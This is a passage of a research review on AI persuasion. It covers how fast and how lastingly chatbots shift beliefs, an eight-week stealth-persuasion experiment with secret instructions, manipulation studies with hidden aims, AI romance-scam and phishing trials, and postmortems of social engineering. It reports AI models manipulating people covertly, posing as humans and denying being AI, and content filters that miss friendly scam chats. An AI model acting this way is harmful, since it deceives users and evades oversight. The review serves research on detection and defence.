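The close fit across 13 groups doesn't prove that the number of claims causes the effect. Nobody varied the number of claims while holding everything else constant, and groups with more claims also tended to have more words. When Hackenburg and colleagues put both in the same statistical model, claims predicted the effect better than words. But besides changing the AI's claims, slowing it lowered people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points, and their enjoyment and sense of being understood by 6 or 7.

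The coached debaters were as persuasive as the slowed AI, although they made only about 4.6 claims per conversation and the AI made 12. This fits poorly with an explanation based on the number of claims. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or something else in their messages compensated for having fewer claims.

If claims do cause persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each one may add a little, that making more of them may raise the chance of including the argument a particular person finds convincing, or that people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A monitor that counted claims would fail to detect a persuader who found the right argument immediately.

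*Just the Facts* tests the role of claims more directly. In an earlier experiment with a GPT-4 model, Costello and colleagues told the AI to be as brief as possible while still being persuasive. This halved its words and cut its claims from about 26 to 18 per conversation, yet belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 13.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the normal version. This result doesn't rule out an effect of volume. If the relationship between claims and effect in the slowed-AI experiment carried over, losing a third of the claims would reduce the effect by only about 1.5 points, and the conspiracy experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7.

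Removing the evidence altogether made a much bigger difference. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, it used analogies and emotional appeals instead, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. A large effect on this kind of belief therefore seems to require some factual content, but how much is still unclear.

Throughput also can't fully explain the speed. The AI in PersuasionTrace wrote messages about as short as the debaters', yet almost half of the people in the timing analysis still changed their views a lot, mostly early in the conversation. High throughput helps explain why AI moves people further than human experts do in the same chat, but it explains less about why some people shift after one or two short messages from anyone.

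### Arguing back

How quickly views move may depend partly on how much the person being persuaded argues back. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were chatting with an AI and others that they were chatting with another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

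Tomaino attributes this to a belief that AI can't change its mind. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many described its position as fixed in advance or said it couldn't really hold an opinion. People have less reason to object when they see no chance of winning the other side over, and those who don't defend their own position may find it easier to abandon.

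The effect doesn't appear everywhere. Costello and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Boissin and others in which conspiracy believers changed their minds about as much when they thought they were talking to a human expert. The topic may account for the difference. Most people can defend a preference for evening exercise, but few can readily answer a detailed point about the temperature at which steel weakens, whoever makes it.

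In the debater experiments, nobody told persuadees whether their partner was an AI, so believing it was one could have contributed to the AI's lead only if people guessed. They may well have guessed, since the AI wrote 294 words in a second, which no person can do. People rated the slowed AI as 7.5 points more human-like than the ordinary one. If Tomaino is right, some may have argued with it more because it seemed more human, which would explain part of its lost advantage without the number of claims playing any role.

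The AI's pace may also suppress objections directly. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages leave people less opportunity to evaluate and answer each claim. Someone who waits 95 seconds for a debater's reply has time to think of a counterargument, while someone who immediately receives 294 words has to read them first and may then answer only one of the points.

### How early a warning would have to come

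Six turns in 14 minutes is a little over two minutes per turn. If the people who move furthest do so in the first two turns, a warning meant to prevent the shift would have to come within about five minutes, and preferably before the first persuasive message, when there is little or no text to judge. Waiting for the persuadee to express agreement would probably delay the warning further. A monitor would therefore need to rely on information available before the conversation starts, such as who runs the chatbot and what they stand to gain.

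An early warning might not be enough, however. In another condition of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief still fell by 9.1 points, not significantly less than the 10.9 in the normal version. Given the uncertainty in these estimates, the warning could have prevented up to about 6 points of movement. People might also be more on guard when warned that someone is lying or wants money than when told that an AI will argue with them about a conspiracy theory.

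A late warning can still be useful if the person hasn't already acted on the new belief, because early shifts in view aren't necessarily permanent. In PersuasionTrace, the people whose views shifted furthest moved partly back even while the AI was still arguing. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, a detailed correction after the conversation left people slightly more sceptical than they had been at the start.

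## Weeks and months: persistence and repeated exposure

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to everyone their persuaders had talked to and asked for new ratings. More than two-thirds of the people from the policy experiments (2,782) replied, between 5 and 10 months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

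The AI kept about 14% of its effect and the humans about 5%, but both shares are imprecise because so little of either effect remained. The AI's remaining effect could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points. Its lead over the human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points but was still statistically significant. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the AI's effect faded faster than the humans' effect. They had some reason to expect that it would, because the AI's long, rapid messages leave little time for scrutiny, and opinions formed without much scrutiny tend not to last.

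About four and a half months after the charity experiment, participants received another £1 and chose how much to donate. Those who had talked to the AI or to a canvasser no longer gave a detectably larger share than the control group.

Shorter follow-ups suggest that much of the loss comes early. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured the decline more often in a pilot for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For about a week, a chatbot told some people that social media is good for mental health and gave others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved views by 0.17 SD while it was running. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later, between 0.06 and 0.08 SD from the fifth week to the eighth, and 0.03 SD in the ninth, when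 it was no longer statistically significant.

### What fades and what lasts

Some effects seem more durable. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an analysis for the research organization Forethought, notes that the original conspiracy dialogues reduced belief by 20% and that the reduction persisted two months later. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025) reports that conversations with an AI cut polarization by 20 percentage points in its first experiment and that the effects persisted for a month. These results don't necessarily conflict with the steep declines above, because an effect that "persisted" could be anywhere from undiminished to barely detectable.

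Two studies found no decline after two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested, with 400 participants, whether reflective conversations with an AI make people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The effect was as large after 14 days as on the first, but the margin of error is wide enough that it could have shrunk by about half. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) measured how far people's moral judgments moved in the direction a chatbot argued for. The gap between the persuasive chatbot and a neutral one was about 11% at first and 13% two weeks later. That study had only about 50 participants, so the increase is weak evidence that the effect grew.

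Two weeks is a short time, and some of these effects may have faded later. But how long an effect lasts probably depends on the subject too. Someone who changes their mind about a tax will hear the other side again from newspapers, colleagues and politicians, while someone who has given up a conspiracy theory about a particular event may never hear anyone answer the AI's rebuttal.

How long an effect appears to last also depends on the wording of the question. In the social media pilot, the effect came mainly from two of the five statements that participants rated. One was that scientists agree social media is harmful, and agreement with it stayed about 0.1 SD lower for eight weeks. Most of the other statements showed little lasting change. People may remember what they were told about the evidence longer than they hold the opinion they formed from it.

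An effect can also seem to fade because participants initially overstated their change of view to be polite to the researchers. If politeness accounts for 6 points of an apparent 12-point shift and is gone by the follow-up, half of the effect will seem to have faded even if the other 6 points last.

Lasting changes in behavior are harder to find. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) followed patients for three to six months after they had used a chatbot around a medical visit. They went to the doctor as often as other patients, and their prescriptions were no different. The study found a marginal difference in their diagnostic tests, which it reports as suggestive rather than conclusive. Even if the difference is real, it may not be a lasting effect of the chatbot, since the patients may have kept consulting other AI tools in the meantime.

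### Talking to the same AI again

A persuader could repeat the conversation to make up for the effect fading. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repetition would sustain or increase the effect, and the longer studies so far only partly resolve the question.

*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) describes Talk2AI, a study in which 770 Italians talked with the same language model once a week for four weeks. Each person discussed either climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics in all four conversations. Each conversation had ten turns, and in the first three the platform offered participants ready-made challenges to the AI, such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?" After each conversation, participants rated how strong their original arguments were and how much the conversation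 had changed their views.

Participants' convictions changed little from week to week. Most people who began highly convinced stayed that way, and ratings typically changed by about 10 points out of 100 between sessions. Their reports of how much they had changed their minds varied more. People who trusted AI reported the most change, but they may have been more willing to credit an AI with changing their minds.

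Talk2AI is better evidence that the second, third and fourth conversations added little than that the first had no effect. Participants gave their first rating after the first conversation, so any shift during it would already be part of the starting point. If views move early and then settle, as in the message-by-message experiments, the four weekly ratings would look much as they did here. The study also had no control group that talked about something else.

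Repetition does seem to change how people feel about the AI. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had access to earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third had neither. Participants felt closer to the chatbot each day, rated it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. Their closeness ratings averaged 4.2 and rose by about 0.6 points over the five days.

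Personalization hardly affected these trends. Closeness grew just as quickly with the chatbot that knew nothing about the person. After the first session, people were less willing to take advice from the two personalized versions, perhaps because they found it unsettling that a new chatbot knew so much about them. The gap had narrowed by the end of the week. Everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, so some of the growing warmth could reflect people getting used to the task.

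By the fifth day of a study by Akbulut and colleagues, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. This closeness might make people easier to persuade, but the study couldn't test that because the chatbot didn't argue for anything.

Two other studies suggest that repetition has limited benefits for both the persuader and the user. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) found that AI's advantage over human persuaders shrank with repeated interactions. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people through four weeks of conversations in which an AI corrected their mistakes about news items. The corrections worked every time, perhaps increasingly well, but when the same people judged new items alone, their accuracy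 fell from week to week.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

People in most of these studies knew what the conversation was about. A company that runs a popular chatbot could instead use stealth persuasion, inserting a position into conversations about other things. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to answers about baseball and sinus treatments. That was easy to notice, but a subtler attempt might not be.

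Velez and colleagues tested a subtler attempt using their own chatbot service. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. The service offered web search, voice conversations and a choice between DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Users could import their settings and preferences from another chatbot. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to use the service for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, to make it familiar. Average trust in the service rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

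The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for eight weeks. In one group, of 1,422 people, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income (regular, unconditional payments to everyone). It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. One of these, of 632 people, also had a single conversation at the end in which an AI openly argued against their view.

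Velez and colleagues chose basic income as the subject, which should have made persuasion easier because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs, money and automation. They also tested the secret instructions on real conversations from the first four weeks to find wording that would make the AI raise the subject often without sounding forced.

Eight weeks with the stealth chatbot moved views by 0.034 SD, about a tenth of the 0.36 SD from the single overt conversation. In a hypothetical vote on payments of $1,500 a month, the stealth chatbot would have shifted support by about 1 percentage point and the overt conversation by 21. The stealth chatbot's effect on views only just reached statistical significance, and its true effect on the vote could easily be zero. Weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building up.

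The low number of persuasive conversations explains part of the gap. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations with the stealth group, and after five weeks a third of the group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home screen. Even so, 40% of the stealth group never saw a mention of basic income. The chatbot would have had even fewer chances to raise other subjects. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems.

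Velez and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who heard the argument. Assignment to the stealth chatbot raised the share of people who heard it argue its side at least once by 51 percentage points. If the secret instructions affected views only through those conversations, the whole 0.034 SD effect must come from about half the group, so the effect on that half is 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.07 SD. The researchers' figure, before rounding, is 0.068.

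| | Effect on views (SD) |
|---|---|
| One overt conversation | 0.36 |
| Stealth chatbot, whole group | 0.034 |
| Stealth chatbot, people who heard the argument | 0.068 |
| Stealth chatbot, people with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.099 |
| Stealth chatbot, people with a recent opening who heard the argument | 0.14 |

Even for people who heard it, the stealth argument had less than a fifth of the overt conversation's effect. A brief mention probably persuades people only weakly. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. Hearing the argument more often made no measurable difference, although even the third of users with the most predicted openings averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations each. The models' ability doesn't explain the small effect, since in an earlier test both moved views on basic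 income by more than half an SD in a single conversation about the subject.

Timing also favors the overt conversation in this comparison. Participants gave their ratings immediately after it, whereas some had heard the stealth argument weeks before the final survey. The last two rows of the table suggest that the delay matters, because the stealth effect was larger among people whose conversations had offered an opening within the previous day, though those people weren't a random group. If the overt effect faded as quickly as in the 2025 follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 0.14 SD would remain after a month, still four times the stealth effect. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey to measure how long both effects lasted, but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

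### What the users noticed

The stealth chatbot had only a small influence, but it slightly worsened users' opinions of the service. People in the stealth group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot felt biased (by 0.12 SD) and that it was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 SD for each). But they trusted it about as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages.

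These differences are little more than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, but the change in how people saw the chatbot was three to four times as large as the change in their views on basic income. A company could notice a difference of this size by surveying thousands of users, provided it had a comparable group whose chatbot had no secret instructions, but it would learn almost nothing from one person's rating.

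Overt persuasion was much more obvious. Participants' ratings of how much the chatbot was trying to persuade them were 1.55 SD higher after the overt conversation than after a chat about autumn. Both groups knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material, so ordinary users might be less suspicious.

### Do laboratory studies overstate the risk?

Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with paid, overt conversations probably overstate the danger to democracies, because such conversations are rare in ordinary use. They cite Anthropic's finding that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, concerned elections or voting. Simon similarly argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost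 of reaching people, which is less than the $100 for traditional campaigning but of the same order of magnitude.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looks for effects outside experiments and finds almost none. In the 2026 midterms, one campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7% of them, and 10% to 20% of those who replied kept texting for an hour or more. Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated advertising, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. In OpenAI's first report on covert foreign campaigns that used its models, none of the five campaigns scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread.

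Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because results from advertisements may not apply to conversations, polls can be wrong for many reasons, and OpenAI can report only the campaigns it has caught. The texting figures can also support the opposite conclusion. At those rates, contacting a million voters would produce 17,000 replies and 1,700 to 3,400 conversations of an hour or more, which no campaign could staff as cheaply with people.

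Linch also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader. But he describes one case where AI did better in the real world than in a test. In an OpenAI test, raters placed GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of those written by people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. When researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum, the accounts reached about the 98th percentile. They also used false identities, including that of a trauma counselor. However, the forum's users ask for arguments, so the AI didn't have to compete for their attention.

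The stealth experiment may also understate what a determined company could do. Its chatbot had a single added instruction, which told it to be brief and to hold back if the subject didn't fit. A company could train the model to persuade, steer it toward biased sources, or have it raise the subject more often. Some of its users would also have relied on its chatbot for years rather than weeks. A shift of 1 percentage point, if real, could decide a close election.

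Each of these steps would make the persuasion easier to notice, as the ratings of the overt conversation suggest. Velez and colleagues add that a stealth campaign has to show up in the chatbot's answers, where outside auditors could look for it. They also expect smaller effects on subjects on which people hold firmer views than on basic income. The experiment is good evidence that a cautious, hidden instruction does little, but it can't rule out a larger effect from a company willing to risk discovery.

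The two sides disagree more about how often a conversation takes place than about how persuasive it is. A company trying to influence millions of people who came for help with recipes or spreadsheets has to wait for an opening and keep its argument short. A fraudster whose target has already replied has neither constraint, so the laboratory results are probably a better guide to what an AI could achieve in that conversation than they are for the company.

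## From changed beliefs to money, choices and actions

Experiments that measure acts such as signing a petition or donating are a better guide to what a persuader could obtain outside a laboratory than those that only ask people to move a slider from, say, 40 to 55. Signing a petition means handing over a name and an email address, and donating means giving up money. The main weakness of these experiments is that researchers can't ethically defraud people or talk them into serious harm, so the acts are small, such as giving away part of a £1 bonus or installing a harmless app.

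### Ten minutes to a donation

For their charity experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They chose Save the Children for the experiment so that the canvassers would be familiar with the charity. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves. After a median of 5 turns and 10 minutes, persuadees chose how much of their £1 bonus to donate.

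People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 percentage points more of the bonus than the control group, or about 21p each. People who talked to the canvassers gave 6.6 points more than the control group. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, but most of the AI's lead came from bigger gifts. Among those who gave, the average gift was about 13p higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

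People part with an unexpected £1 more easily than with money already in their bank account, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not hold for large or recurring donations. The effect had faded by the follow-up, but that matters less here because the charity still had the money given the first time.

The persuadees' own accounts reveal little about how the AI persuaded them. They rated it above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, although its instructions covered only one. The widest gap, 15 points, was in how far the conversation had helped them plan when and how to give. As Hackenburg and colleagues note, people who feel convinced may give high ratings for everything. An investigator who asked persuadees which tactic had worked on them would have the same problem.

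### Seven minutes to a signature

Short conversations also affect political actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each experiment used eight real petitions, on subjects such as electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. The AI was instructed to get people to sign without revealing that it was trying to persuade them, and conversations averaged 4.9 turns and 7 minutes. To count as having signed, participants had to enter their full name and email address on a separate page, agree to receive updates from the campaign and click a button. They could stop at any point.

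In the first experiment, the share of people who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher after talking to the persuasive AI than after a neutral chat. In the second, which used newer models and different strategies, it was 19.7 points higher.

The AI had less effect on how much people gave. In the first experiment, participants donated 4.9 percentage points more of a bonus to the organization behind the petition, or 8p on average. They also did slightly more of a tedious clicking task that raised money for it, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded. The AI in the charity experiment obtained a much larger share of people's bonuses, probably in part because it was asking for money, whereas the AI's main task here was to get a signature.

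*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.5 million petitions on Change.org, which had added a "write with AI" tool. The tool changed the petitions people wrote but not how well the petitions did. This doesn't contradict the experiments, because the tool helped people write petitions and didn't interact with potential signers. It does suggest that AI makes little difference to a campaign if it only improves the text.

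### Does belief have to change first?

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also collected the most signatures. That pattern would be expected if a conversation first changed what people thought of a cause and they then acted on their new opinion. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

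Those correlations are weak evidence on their own. They are based on only 15 and 8 data points, so the true values could be well above zero. The eight strategies also raised the signature rate by similar amounts, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

The results for one strategy, telling the AI to provide facts about the issue, are more convincing. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for other instructions, but produced about the same number of signatures. In the second, it was again among the best strategies at changing opinions but produced the fewest signatures. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act did better, at 21.2 points, and letting the AI choose freely among all the strategies did best.

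Opinions changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who had already supported it. Hackenburg and colleagues checked that this wasn't just because supporters had no room left to move up the scale. They compare the pattern to the difference between persuading voters and getting supporters to turn out.

A person can act on a cause without changing their opinion of it, though some other belief may have to change first. Someone who has always wanted to protect trees might sign a petition only after coming to think that a signature would help. A monitor that tracked opinions on the issue would detect no change in that person, even though the conversation had led them to do what the persuader wanted.

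Beliefs can also change without any effect on behavior, as Google DeepMind's experiments show.

### More manipulation, similar results

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants discussed a decision with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns. The model always had a hidden aim, such as steering participants toward the riskier of two investment funds.

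The researchers gave the model this aim in two ways. Under explicit steering, they told it to use particular manipulative techniques (which the paper calls cues), such as appeals to fear or guilt and false claims that time is running out. Under non-explicit steering, they gave it the same kind of aim without telling it to manipulate, and told it not to deceive people or invent information. The control group read the one-sided information cards instead.

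Afterwards, the researchers tested participants' behavior in two ways. They asked for a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or agreeing to consult an adviser. They also let participants give their own bonus to a campaign group, invest it in their chosen mix of funds or exchange it for a trial of a food supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end. The percentages below come from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

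| Behavior | Information cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donate from bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: consult an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invest bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: consult an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: pay for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI had a statistically significant effect on only two of the six behaviors, signing a petition and investing the bonus. Its effect on beliefs was often much larger. In finance, among people who initially preferred the fund that the AI or the cards argued against, over 60% switched after talking to the AI, compared with 35% after reading the cards. In health, explicit steering also made more people switch than the cards did (55% versus 46%), but it had no detectable effect on their subsequent behavior.

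Neither of the two significant results measures obedience alone. The petition always matched the participant's final opinion, and a signature counted only if it also served the persuader's aim, so an AI that changed opinions would raise the count even if it made nobody more willing to sign a petition. The bonus went into whatever mix of funds the participant had settled on, so investing it may show confidence in that mix more than agreement with the AI.

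In the policy studies, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative cue under explicit steering, compared with 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the model obtained almost the same number of signatures and donations under both. Explicit steering changed beliefs more in some cases, including among people in the finance studies who already leaned toward the fund the model was promoting. The frequency of manipulation therefore did not reliably predict its success.

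Akbulut and colleagues also found that beliefs changed less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it attacked an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. No cue they examined was significantly associated with behavior. The model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, so the smaller change in belief doesn't prove that frightening people backfires. Another language model counted the cues, and it matched human judgments on only 57% of a set of difficult examples, so its errors could have hidden a weak relationship between cues and behavior.

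Results from one country may not apply to another. Participants in India made more commitments on policy and health than those in Britain and America, even though fewer of them became more convinced of their initial view. These figures include people who only read the cards, so participants in India may be generally more willing to agree to such requests rather than more susceptible to AI.

An earlier experiment also suggests that a hidden aim matters more than a list of techniques. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. In the financial scenarios, for example, one product probably didn't exist and another had a subscription that would eventually exceed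 the buyer's budget. Participants discussed each decision for at least 10 turns with one of three versions of GPT-4o. One tried to help, another had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and the third had the same aim plus a list of established manipulation tactics.

In the emotional scenarios, participants shifted to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative version, compared with 13% with the helpful one. In the financial scenarios, the manipulative versions caused such shifts in about 60% of cases. The paper reports 28% for the helpful version in its results and 36% in its abstract, but the gap is large either way. But nobody lost any money, and people may be more careful when buying for themselves than when choosing an unbranded product for an imaginary customer.

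The list of tactics made no clear difference to these shifts, but it may have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 29% of people who talked to the version with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% for the simpler version and none for the helpful one. With roughly 40 people in each group, the gap between the first two groups is only about six people. Most participants still called both manipulative versions helpful.

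### A week of conversation

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer befriends or courts someone by text for weeks or months, then steers them into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI could handle the friendship stage. They told 22 volunteers that they would be chatting with two people for a study of how relationships form online. One partner was a person recruited from a university and given six hours of training, and the other was an AI. The researchers asked the volunteers to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days, only by text, and kept the conversations platonic.

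On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 10 volunteers (46%), and the human partners persuaded 4 (18%). Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more, and they sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

A difference of six people is too small for a reliable estimate of the AI's advantage. The partners also recommended different apps, a productivity app for the AI and a puzzle game for the humans, so some volunteers may have preferred one app. The human partners lacked the experience of real scammers, and installing an app is a much smaller step than investing one's savings. The trial also does not show how quickly an AI could gain compliance, because the researchers scheduled the request for the last day. By then, a volunteer who followed the instructions had spent at least an hour and 45 minutes with each partner.

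Some volunteers briefly suspected the AI but accepted its explanations. One asked whether "he" was using AI to write his answers and accepted the reply that he was typing between work projects. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but the task had also become much easier because the volunteers now knew that exactly one of their two partners was an AI and had a human to compare it with, advantages that someone receiving messages from a stranger doesn't have.

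Asking directly didn't reveal the AI either. Gressel and colleagues asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five versions of the question "Are you an AI?", 20 times each per model. The models were instructed to pose as a person, and none ever disclosed being an AI. All three models are now old, so the result may not hold for their successors.

The researchers then tested whether three widely available content filters would flag such conversations. For ethical reasons, they used artificial conversations written by GPT-4.1, 250 of each type. The romance scams each covered seven days and stopped before any request for money. Human experts checked a sample of them for realism. A conversation counted as flagged if the filter flagged at least one message in it.

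| Type of conversation | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Google Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance scam | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Llama Guard, a filter made by Meta, caught most of the scams that contained threats or suspicious payments. The other two filters mainly check for abusive language, which polite scammers avoid. Gressel and colleagues put the OpenAI filter's detection rate for romance scams at zero. It flagged almost a fifth of these scams, but the researchers found that every flag was a mistake. In one case, it classified an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

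OpenAI's filter may still be somewhat useful, since it flagged the romance scams 47 times as often as ordinary chats, and a flag can help even if the filter raised it for the wrong reason. But the romance scams ran to at least 200 turns each. If the ordinary chats were shorter, the filter had fewer chances to flag them by mistake, and the difference could come from length alone. The messages in the friendship stage are friendly, so a filter that judges each one separately has little to detect.

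### A single email

A phishing email tricks the recipient into clicking a harmful link or giving away information. The recipient only has to mistake the email for a genuine one and respond as people normally do to email, so phishing doesn't require a conversation or a change of opinion.

By 2024, AI could already match human experts at getting people to click links in phishing emails. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 54% of recipients clicked a link in an email that an AI had produced without human help, the same rate as for emails by human experts. The rate was 56% for emails from an AI with some human help and 12% for a control group of emails. However, many attacks succeed only if the person goes on to enter a password or download a file after clicking.

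Older people are a common target of fraud. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that AI-written emails compromised 11% of 108 senior volunteers. This result doesn't show whether older people are harder to fool than the recipients in the 2024 trial, because the two trials had different participants and emails, and being compromised may be a stricter test than clicking.

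*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) examined whether recipients would notice anything wrong with AI-written phishing emails. One group rated these emails, and another rated emails from the APWG, an industry group that collects reports of phishing. The AI-written emails seemed more realistic and less suspicious, even though both groups knew a moderate amount about phishing. The comparison probably favors the AI, because emails that reach the APWG are often ones that somebody has already recognized as phishing. Participants only rated the emails, so the study can't show how many would have clicked. But people asked to judge how suspicious an email is are probably paying closer attention than they would to their own inbox.

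## Postmortems of social engineering: how long it took and who noticed

Social engineering is getting into systems or obtaining money by talking people into helping. After a serious case, the victim, a regulator or a plaintiff sometimes publishes an account of what happened. These postmortems cover events that researchers can't ethically stage, such as a theft of billions of dollars, and they often record when contact began and when somebody noticed. Nearly all the persuaders were human, so the cases are weak evidence of how fast an AI could do the same. They are more useful on detection, because someone monitoring a call or an email has much the same task whether a person or a machine is doing the persuading.

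### Less than a minute

Phishing is the fastest kind of attack. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study of security incidents, found that the median time from opening an email to clicking a malicious link was 21 seconds. People who were fooled took another 28 seconds to enter their data. Verizon reports these times alongside results from simulated phishing, in which companies send harmless fake phishing emails to their own staff, so the times may not come from real attacks.

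The times also leave out people who didn't click, who are nearly all of those targeted. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* gives a median click rate of 1.4% for simulated email campaigns and about 2% for simulated calls and text messages. The second figure is based on only 35 campaigns, compared with 8,395 for email.

A human monitor is unlikely to warn the first victim within 49 seconds. But a warning can still reach people who haven't opened the message, and a company can make a stolen password useless. Cloudflare, an internet security company, did both when attackers texted at least 76 of its employees a link to a copy of its login page (Cloudflare, 2022).

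| Time (UTC), July 20, 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:13 | Attackers register a web address resembling Cloudflare's |
| 22:49 | Texts go out, all in less than a minute |
| 22:50 | Employees begin reporting them |
| 22:52 | Security staff confirm that company devices block the address |
| 22:58 | Cloudflare warns all employees |
| 23:26 | The hosting company takes the fake page down |
| 23:37 | Cloudflare resets the stolen passwords |

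Nine minutes is a very quick response, but it is 11 times as long as the 49 seconds in Verizon's data. Three employees entered their passwords, which the fake page passed to the attackers immediately. The attackers' logins then failed because Cloudflare's systems also require a physical security key that doesn't work with a fake site. Those failed logins helped the security team work out whose passwords had leaked.

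The earliest sign of the attack was a new web address using Cloudflare's name, which the attackers registered 36 minutes before sending the texts. Cloudflare watches for such addresses, but this one was too new to have appeared in the published list of registrations.

Cloudflare's employees were effective at raising the alarm, even though more than 90% of reports to the security team turn out not to be threats. The company still encourages people to report anything odd. It can accept so many false alarms because a mistaken report takes some of an expert's time and doesn't accuse anyone. A bank that froze a customer's account after every report could not tolerate the same error rate.

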